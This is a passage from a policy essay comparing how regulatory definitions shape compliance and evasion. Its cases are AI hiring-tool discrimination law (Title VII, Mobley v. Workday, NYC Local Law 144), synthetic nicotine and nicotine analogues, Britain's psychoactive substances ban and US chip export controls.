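The reversal was right about the law's purpose, and it means companies can no longer buy a general exemption. But whether a particular service is common carriage still depends on how the FCC labels it. If Congress or a later court put broadband back in the telecommunications category, the FTC would again lose authority over broadband, but it could still pursue the same company over its other products.

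AT&T settled in November 2019 for $60 million in partial refunds. It also agreed that any advertisement calling data "unlimited" would disclose important restrictions close to the claim, not just in a link or pop-up. The FTC had said that the company slowed data for at least 3.5 million customers (Associated Press, 2019), so the average refund was at most about $17. The settlement came eight years after the slowdowns began and five years after the FTC sued. The FCC could not have obtained refunds, and it could penalize only violations from the previous year.

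## Discrimination in hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies whether an employer rejects applicants after an interview, a written test or a software score. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies only when an employer uses a certain kind of automated tool. Because both laws address the same harm, their triggers are easier to compare than those for regulating uranium and advertising.

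The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII and parallel laws on age and disability against private employers. Workers can also sue, but they must first file a charge with the agency.

### Treatment and impact

Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Employers can do this through software. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

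Disparate impact means using a neutral requirement that excludes one group much more than another and that the job does not justify. The applicant does not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). At its power station in North Carolina, the company had confined Black workers to the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company began requiring new hires in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests and have a high school diploma. About 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

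The date of the change suggests evasion, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not need to reject that finding, because it held unanimously that Title VII also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show a business need for them. If the law had banned only intentional discrimination, Duke Power could have replaced its racial rule with a diploma rule and kept most of the discriminatory effect.

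Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Applicants must identify a practice and show that it caused a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have served the business equally well with less disparity.

Federal guidelines from 1978 include a quick check for disparities called the four-fifths rule. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 100 of the men and 51 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 34 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.68. Because that is below four-fifths, or 0.8, federal agencies would generally regard it as evidence of disparate impact. If the software had passed 60 women, the ratio would have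 been exactly 0.8.

The rule is only a rough guide. If an employer picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference is two people and could easily be due to chance. A ratio of 0.9 across a million applications would satisfy the rule but would almost certainly not be due to chance. Courts therefore also consider whether a difference is statistically significant.

### Who the laws cover

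Title VII protects employees and people applying to become employees, but not independent contractors, who are legally in business for themselves. Courts classify a worker mainly by how much control the company has over the way the person works. The contract's label for the worker is not decisive.

In the 1980s Microsoft hired freelance editors and software testers under agreements that labeled them independent contractors, although they worked the same hours as its employees, under the same supervisors. After the tax authorities decided that they were employees, Microsoft redesigned the arrangement by moving many of them to temporary staffing agencies, which became their formal employers. Workers sued for employee benefits, and Microsoft settled for about $97 million in 2000. The dispute did not concern discrimination, but discrimination law uses a similar test of control to decide who is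 an employee. Under Title VII the staffing agencies might have protected Microsoft less, because courts can treat both an agency and its client as employers.

A company that gives up enough control over its workers can lawfully use contractors and stay outside Title VII. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 still protects contractors from race discrimination, but only if it is intentional, so a contractor cannot use the Act to challenge software for its disparate impact alone.

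Title VII and the disability law also exempt employers with fewer than 15 employees, and the age law exempts those with fewer than 20. Congress wanted to spare small businesses the cost of lawsuits. Since contractors do not count toward the minimum, a firm with 12 employees and 40 genuine contractors is exempt even if it discriminates against its employees.

The laws also limit which businesses workers can sue. They cover employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Congress chose those words long before companies sold software that screens applicants.

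### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening software from Workday, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies.

Workday answered that the discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. The EEOC supported Mobley, arguing that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of employers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

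In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted only the second argument. She wrote that an employment agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself. But he had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional role, deciding whom to reject and whom to consider further. That would make Workday their agent, and an agent counts as an employer.

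Using software made no difference, because courts had always asked what task an employer delegated, not how the agent performed it. Lin wrote that treating software differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable when the employer didn't know.

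Lin's test does not cover all hiring software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in the decision. Calling itself a vendor did not help Workday, but a company might avoid being an agent by changing its product to apply only criteria the employer has chosen. The employer would then be responsible for the result, which would be reasonable if it understood the criteria well enough to notice that they were discriminatory.

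Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because a company can know that its product disadvantages a group without intending it to. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Mobley had been rejected every time he applied, across many industries, and this, with his claims about biased training data, was enough at that early stage.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim against Workday proceed as a collective action, which similarly placed people can choose to join. It was open to people aged 40 or over whose applications Workday's AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" since September 2020 without recommending them. Workday objected that its products did not recommend anyone. Lin noted in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the company's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and that one of its tools rated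 the match between applicants' skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also said that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

In January 2026 Workday tried again to end the claims, arguing that the age law protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. HR Dive reported that Workday also cited *Loper Bright*, which it said undermined an earlier California ruling in favor of applicants. Lin let the claims continue and in July refused an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

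More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported. Its main arguments were:

- There is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.
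- Its customers decide whether to switch on the tools, how to configure them and whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it.
- Plaintiffs described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people joined the case after employers had rejected or ignored them, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had made rejection more likely. The missing data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. In June, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot use it in place of the missing data.

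Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She decided within about a year and a half of the first complaint whether the law could apply to Workday, but after more than three years nobody has established in court whether its tools disadvantage older applicants.

### New York City's audit requirement

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, makes employers publish some of the figures that plaintiffs like Mobley lack, though only for race, ethnicity and sex. Its definition of an "automated employment decision tool" starts with "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The process must produce a simple result, such as a score or ranking, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion.

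An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

| | Title VII | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Discrimination by a covered employer, agency or agent | Use of a covered tool in hiring or promotion |
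| Is a large disparity illegal? | Yes, unless the employer can justify the practice | No, but the employer must publish it |
| Who must act on AI screening tools | Employers, and vendors acting as their agents | Employers and employment agencies |
| Who enforces it | The EEOC and people who say they suffered discrimination | The city |

Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

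Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a rating of experience. If the score counts for 40 percent and the other factors for 30 percent each, the law applies because the score outweighs every other factor. If the employer reduces the score to 33 percent and raises the interview to 34, the law no longer applies unless the score can overrule the other factors, even though the same software still evaluates the same people.

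That makes this definition much harder to enforce than the FCC's frequency rules. The definition names a technology, but whether it applies depends on how much a company's recruiters rely on a score, which no one outside the company can measure.

### The search for audits

Soon after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence that employers were obeying it. They behaved like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its profiles on two job sites, but did not submit applications. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that among 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

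These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use automated tools, or might give them too little weight for the law to apply. It might have emailed its notice to people after they applied, which the law allows and the students could not have seen. It might also have ignored the law. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell a violation from a lawful absence.

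The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to fall outside the definition. Another posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant workers.

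In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors had told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market fail that test, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

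Title VII gives employers a reason to keep poor audit results private. Local Law 144 does not penalize a low impact ratio, but applicants could use one as evidence in a disparate-impact suit. The city's fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a large discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might conclude that posting the audit is riskier than breaking the city's law.

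Published ratios can also hide a problem at one employer, because the city allows companies using the same tool to combine their data. For example, ten employers might each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine select 50 of each, and the tenth selects 50 men but only 30 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.6, but the combined ratio is 0.96.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The larger collection is useful for studying the tools, but researchers still can't tell from it how many employers should have published an audit.

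### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from the law's start in July 2023 to June 2025. His December 2025 report found the system ineffective. City officials had trouble detecting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to his announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years and correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers obeyed, because a candidate who never receives a notice is unlikely to know that software scored the application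 and so has no reason to complain.

The audit shows that weak enforcement added to the problems caused by the definition. Better-trained staff could have found more of the 17 cases, but the city would still have needed information from inside companies to determine whether a tool was covered. It could require every large employer, including those that claim not to use a covered tool, to file a short statement each year. Filing nothing would then be a violation, and filing a false statement would carry a clearer legal risk.

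The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### The federal retreat

Title VII has a clearer ban and stronger remedies, but they depend partly on the EEOC, which has stopped using some of its power. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. The agency had also deleted its guidance on AI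 and adverse impact, which it had cited a year earlier in support of Mobley.

The administration argued that disparate-impact law pushes employers to balance their workforces by race and sex to avoid being sued, and so encourages the discrimination that Title VII forbids. An employer that adjusts results only to meet the four-fifths rule's ratio of 0.8 could be treating individuals differently because of their race. But Title VII lets employers keep a test that predicts job performance, unless they refuse an equally good alternative. The objection is therefore stronger against careless use of the four-fifths rule than against disparate-impact law as a whole.

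An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact is still part of Title VII and private plaintiffs can still sue. But they have lost the support of the EEOC, which can demand records before anyone files a lawsuit and can seek relief for a whole group without asking a judge to certify a class. Private plaintiffs usually have to get a class certified first, as Mobley is now trying to do. Few rejected applicants would pay for a statistical expert to investigate why they were turned down for a job they might not have got anyway.

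The federal retreat also weakened Local Law 144. The city law does not ban disparities, however large, and it relied partly on the threat of federal action to make employers respond to bad audit results. Private employers now face little of that threat, though they still risk private suits.

### State laws

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal government does. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

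These laws mention AI, but what they mainly prohibit is discrimination. An Illinois employer that described its software as ordinary statistics might argue that it owed applicants no AI notice, but the state's general ban on discrimination would still apply. California has addressed the evidence problem more directly. Since October 2025, it has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, which should make it easier to prove a disparity later.

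Colorado tried to combine both kinds of trigger in a broader law that its governor signed in May 2024. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including hiring, which the EU's AI Act also lists as a high-risk use. Developers and businesses that use their systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state attorney general could enforce these duties, but individuals could not sue under the law.

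The phrase "substantial factor" in Colorado's law raised much the same question as New York's "substantially assist", because a business could say that its staff made the real decision. Technology companies and employers objected to the cost of compliance, and the governor asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a narrower version, legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Employers thus had more than two years after the signing before any of its duties could apply, though the state's ordinary discrimination law covered their hiring throughout.

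## Synthetic nicotine and export-controlled chips

An employer in New York City can avoid Local Law 144 by giving a software score slightly less weight, but makers of e-cigarettes and computer chips had to redesign their products to fall outside US rules that relied on narrow physical definitions. Congress then fixed the nicotine definition by statute, and a federal agency fixed the chip definition by rule.

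### Nicotine without tobacco

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products. The act defined these as products "made or derived from tobacco" for human consumption, as quoted in *Analysis and differentiation of tobacco-derived and synthetic nicotine products*. This definition suited a market in which nicotine came from tobacco leaves. In 2016 the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes, whose makers then needed advance approval for new products.

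Puff Bar, a brand of flavored disposable e-cigarettes, first grew because of a different boundary, the one between cartridges and disposables. In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would concentrate enforcement on flavored cartridges, which were then popular with teenagers. Disposables also lacked approval but were not the priority, and Puff Bar's sales rose. In July 2020 the company stopped selling online in the United States, and the FDA told it to remove its products from the market.

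Puff Bar returned in February 2021 with nicotine that it said came from "a patented manufacturing process, not from tobacco". Health groups quoted the claim in *Synthetic nicotine and Puff Bar* (2021), a letter urging the FDA to act. Laboratory-made nicotine is chemically identical to the natural kind and similarly addictive. *An Assessment of Vape Shop Products in California* reports that its makers called it purer because tobacco-leaf extracts may contain contaminants. Purity could be a genuine reason to switch, but Puff Bar did so seven months after the FDA's warning and claimed to be exempt from tobacco law, which suggests that it mainly wanted to escape the law's definition of a tobacco product.

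The brand was popular with teenagers, though it is hard to say how much the new nicotine contributed. In 2021, 26.1 percent of high school students who used e-cigarettes named Puff Bar as their usual brand, more than twice the share of the next brand (Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues, 2021, *Notes from the Field*). The survey ran from January to May, so it began before the relaunch. A year later, 29.7 percent of middle and high school e-cigarette users had used a Puff Bar in the past month, but only 14.5 percent called it their usual brand (Cooper, Park-Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Notes from the Field*).

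Sales data do not show a surge after the relaunch. *Detecting changes in tobacco product marketplace prominence*, by FDA researchers Pitts, Trigger and Kelley (2024), found that Puff Bar's tracked retail sales peaked in mid-2020 and fell through mid-2022. The data come from checkout scanners, which miss online purchases, so total sales may have held up better.

*E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* (Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that disposables as a group grew from 24.7 percent of e-cigarette units sold in January 2020 to 51.8 percent in December 2022. The FDA's focus on cartridges probably explains more of this growth than synthetic nicotine does. In 2021 sellers described only 2.13 percent of the refill liquids sampled in *Synthetic nicotine e-liquids sold in US online vape shops* as synthetic.

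The FDA could arguably also have regulated synthetic nicotine products as drugs. Drug law covers articles intended to affect the body, and Robert Jackler, a Stanford researcher who studies tobacco marketing, told CBS News that if these products were not tobacco products, they were unapproved drugs. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2010 that the FDA must generally treat e-cigarettes as tobacco products unless the seller makes medical claims, but that case concerned nicotine from tobacco. The FDA said it was "actively investigating" and looked forward to working with Congress.

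Congress used a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022, to add products "containing nicotine from any source" to the definition of a tobacco product. The change took effect on April 14, and companies had until May 14 to apply for approval. After July 13, when the grace period ended, nobody could lawfully sell a synthetic product without approval. Counting from Puff Bar's return, the gap lasted 13 months to the signing, 14 to the effective date, and 17 to the end of the grace period.

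More than 200 companies applied to sell nearly one million products. By October 7 the FDA had refused to accept applications for more than 889,000 of them because they did not meet the minimum requirements (FDA, 2022). It had also sent more than 60 warning letters to manufacturers.

After the amendment, the source of a product's nicotine no longer affected whether the FDA could regulate it, but unauthorized products stayed on sale. By June 2023 the FDA had authorized only tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes, Ali and colleagues noted, yet Elf Bar, a flavored disposable, had been the third-best-selling brand in December 2022.

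### Nicotine analogues

The new definition depends on the word "nicotine", which the law defines as a specific chemical with the formula C10H14N2. Chemists can replace one of nicotine's hydrogen atoms with a methyl group (CH3) to make 6-methyl nicotine, which has the formula C11H16N2. It is an analogue of nicotine, a compound with a similar structure, and acts on some of the same receptors in the brain.

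Companies began selling 6-methyl nicotine vapes in the United States as "PMTA exempt" in October 2023, according to *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog*. The premarket tobacco product application (PMTA) is the approval process that Congress had just extended to synthetic nicotine. Tobacco companies had studied nicotine analogues since the 1970s, partly to prepare for possible nicotine rules, according to *What are nicotine analogs?* by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative.

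The health evidence is incomplete. The FDA and independent researchers have said analogues may be more potent and addictive than nicotine, according to KSL's *Nicotine-like chemicals in US vapes may be more potent than nicotine*. Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR) called the data on 6-methyl nicotine very sparse in *6-methylnicotine in e-cigarettes* (2026). Approval rules would normally require the manufacturer to supply such data before selling the product.

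Product labels do not reliably show what a pouch contains. Ciancio, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Nicotine Analogues in Oral Pouch Products and Associated Marketing Claims*, tested 15 pouches from five brands. Pouches labeled with a dose contained between 4 and 16.5 percent of it. One brand claimed to use nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, but its pouches contained 6-methyl nicotine. Three of the brands claimed to be exempt from FDA regulation.

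All four pouches from a brand called Sett also contained traces of ordinary nicotine. That may bring them under the FDA's authority after all, because the law covers products "containing nicotine from any source" and, read literally, sets no minimum amount. The same argument could apply to Choice cigarettes, which are apparently filled with hemp. *Synthetic Nicotine Analogue, Nicotine and CBD in US-marketed “Tobacco-Free” Cigarettes* (Jabba, Caceres and colleagues, 2026) reports that they contained 6-methyl nicotine and about a thousandth of the nicotine in a Newport. A manufacturer could avoid this argument by purifying its ingredients to remove the nicotine while keeping the analogue.

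As of October 2026, 36 months after the first analogue vapes went on sale, neither Congress nor the FDA had closed this gap. The FDA was still using the 2022 definition in a May warning letter to an online pouch seller (FDA, 2026). The agency could still regulate analogues under drug law, as Truth Initiative wants it to. In February, the FDA's letter *Beach Weekend Management LLC dba Nic and Jet Fuel* (2026) treated two "Nicotina Energy" products as unapproved drugs, but it did not settle how the agency would treat analogues generally. Indiana has banned products made with analogues, and California and Denver have included them in their flavor restrictions.

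South Korea went through the same sequence faster. Its revised tobacco law took effect on April 24, 2026, and by early August shops were selling "nicotine-free" vapes, some of which contained nicotine analogues or nicotine itself, according to *'Nicotine-free' vapes raise concerns as tests find nicotine, analogues* (Ko, 2026).

Alcohol law has largely avoided this problem. *Legal Tetrahydrocannabinol in the US*, a paper on cannabis loopholes, notes that federal law regulates alcoholic drinks by their ethanol content, whatever plant the maker ferments. This works because one compound causes the intoxication. The 2022 nicotine amendment took the same approach, but nicotine has a commercially useful substitute. *Toxicity, Chemistry, and Public Health Relevance of Emerging Nicotine Analog Vapes* (Raghu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining products by their effect on nicotine receptors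 instead.

### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

The United Kingdom has tried defining banned drugs by their effects. In the early 2010s, British shops openly sold "legal highs", drugs whose makers altered the molecule slightly each time the government banned a version. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state.

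Beer and coffee are psychoactive too, so the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, tobacco, food and medicines. It also exempts drugs already banned by name under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which carries heavier penalties. Possessing a substance covered only by the 2016 act is not a crime except in prison. The act's wording might cover 6-methyl nicotine, since the exemption is for nicotine, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the substance is psychoactive.

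Even before the act took effect, officials had to decide whether it covered poppers, which are alkyl nitrites that people inhale for a brief rush. Poppers widen blood vessels, and the government's drug advisers concluded that any effect on the brain was only indirect. In March 2016 a minister accepted that poppers were outside the definition, according to Scene's *‘Poppers’ not a Psychoactive Substance*. But in August 2018 the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough to meet the definition. The case concerned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, but The Conversation noted that the ruling had implications for poppers. The advisers later drafted an explicit exemption for them (ACMD).

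Sellers of nitrous oxide also claimed the exemption for medicines, because hospitals use the gas for pain relief. In 2017 the Court of Appeal rejected that defense for canisters that were not made for medical use and that the defendants meant to supply for recreation. The advisers later recommended leaving nitrous oxide under the 2016 act, partly because listing it under the older law could burden many legitimate medical and industrial users (ACMD). The government listed it anyway in November 2023. The 2016 act's effects-based definition already covered the gas, but ministers wanted to make possession for recreational use a crime, and only listing did that.

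The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the act had largely ended open sales. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Use fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24. The review could not compare the country with a similar one that had no ban, but it found no sign that people had become less willing to admit using the drugs.

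Street dealers replaced shops as the main source, particularly for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. Use remained high among homeless people and prisoners. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a campaign group that favors legal regulation of drugs, called this an admission of "extensive failure". That is too harsh given the fall in overall use, but Transform was right that the act failed in one of its main aims, since chemists kept producing new substances after the ban.

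The effects-based law removed one reason to redesign drugs, but the Home Office suggested two that remained. A new molecule could still escape the heavier penalties of the 1971 act, and because the drug trade is global, altering a molecule could still be profitable in countries that ban drugs by name. The law also made prosecution depend on laboratory work. Forensic scientists must match each seized substance to a reference sample, and if nobody has tested that compound for psychoactivity, the police must decide whether a prosecution is worth the effort.

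### Chips for China

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, required companies to get a license before sending certain advanced chips to China. It wanted to slow Chinese work on military AI and supercomputers. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the bureau measured two things. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits:

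- **Performance:** a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- **Interconnect speed:** 600 gigabytes per second, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

The A100, made by the American company Nvidia, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

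A slower interconnect leaves chips waiting for data, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips keep calculating while data is on its way. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The export limit made the work harder, but V3 still performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a license, which covered the A800 and H800. The bureau also worried that Chinese buyers would simply use more chips, each with a lower score. It therefore added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip was also covered if it reached either of these combinations, although the bureau let exporters of some weaker chips notify it instead of getting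 a license:

- a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6
- a score of 1,600 and a density of 3.2

If a designer halves a chip that scores 5,000 on 800 square millimeters, each half scores only 2,500, but its density is still 6.25, so it remains covered. These lower limits apply only to chips that a company designs or markets for data centers, so coverage under them depends partly on intended use.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on about 814 square millimeters, a density of 2.9. Its score was just below the 2,400 threshold in the first combination, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold in the second.

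| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 could calculate only about 15 percent as fast as the H100. But the bureau no longer counted interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second. The new rule did not limit memory either, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100. Fast memory matters when a trained model answers users, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's stored numbers. The H20 could match or beat the H100 at some of that work. The bureau had designed its limits mainly for training, while developers were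 starting to use more of their computing power to run models.

In April 2025 the bureau told Nvidia by letter that the H20 also needed a license, citing the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

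In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule let the bureau consider licenses case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 was within both limits but still needed a license, because the rule changed how the bureau reviewed applications and kept the threshold above which a chip needs a license.

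### Repair by statute and by agency rule

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nicotine | February 2021 | April 2022, when the statute took effect | 14 |
| Nicotine analogues | October 2023 | Still open in October 2026 | 36 so far |
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 | October 2023, by agency rule | 11 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025, by agency letter | About 14 |

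The bureau closed its first gap only three months faster than Congress closed the nicotine gap, although its powers were much easier to use. Congress had expressly authorized it to decide which goods need export licenses, and it can restrict a particular chip by writing to the manufacturer. It had used such a letter to restrict the A100 and H100 in August 2022, before it published any rule. Its delays over the A800 and H20 therefore came more from deciding what to do than from legal procedure, because officials had to weigh security against relations with China and Nvidia's sales.

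The difference was larger the second time. The bureau could restrict the H20 without asking Congress, whereas the FDA cannot rewrite the statutory definition of nicotine. But the administration reversed the H20 restriction after only about three months, and no president could reverse the nicotine amendment alone, because it is a statute.

Each repair closed the gap that companies had just used but left others open. Congress extended the law to nicotine from any source but still defined nicotine by its chemical formula. The bureau dropped interconnect speed as a criterion but did not control memory speed in finished chips. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centers abroad, because rules on exporting hardware generally do not cover remote use.

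### Designing to a published limit

Nvidia's defenders say that a company that builds to a published limit is obeying the law. A carmaker whose cars emit just under the legal limit for pollution has complied with it. Officials may have set the chip limits so that American companies could keep selling weaker products. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology.

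A redesign is easier to defend as compliance when it reduces what the rule was meant to limit. That defense is fairly strong for the H20, which gave up about 85 percent of the H100's calculating speed. It is weaker for the A800, which lost a third of its interconnect speed but no calculating speed, and had no purpose except to meet the rule. It is very weak for Puff Bar, because changing the source of the nicotine did not reduce the risk of addiction. The same test would also work for AI developers who train models just below a compute threshold.

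But the test requires officials to agree on what the limit is for. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her approach would discourage minimal redesigns, but a company that followed the published numbers could not know whether its chip would stay legal to export long enough to recover the cost of designing it.

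## Genetically engineered crops

Among industries with boundary disputes, farming offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Plant breeders have submitted much the same crops to regulators in the United States, the European Union and Canada, which fear similar harms, such as new weeds and damage to wildlife, but chose different triggers for regulation. Chipmakers and e-cigarette companies, by contrast, changed their products to suit one country's rules.

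Suppose three breeders each want a wheat that survives a certain herbicide. The first treats seeds with radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keeps the plants that survive spraying. The second uses gene editing to change the plant's DNA at a chosen place. The third inserts a gene from another species, which makes the wheat transgenic. Process-based regulation depends on how the breeder made the plant, so the three wheats may face different rules, whereas product-based regulation depends on the plant's traits, so all three face the same rules.

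A process trigger is a kind of technology-defined mandate. A product trigger is closer to an effects-defined mandate, but it applies to a crop's traits rather than to the harm they may cause. A regulator can test for herbicide tolerance before anyone plants a field, whereas weeds that resist the herbicide may appear only after years of spraying.

### Scotts's bluegrass

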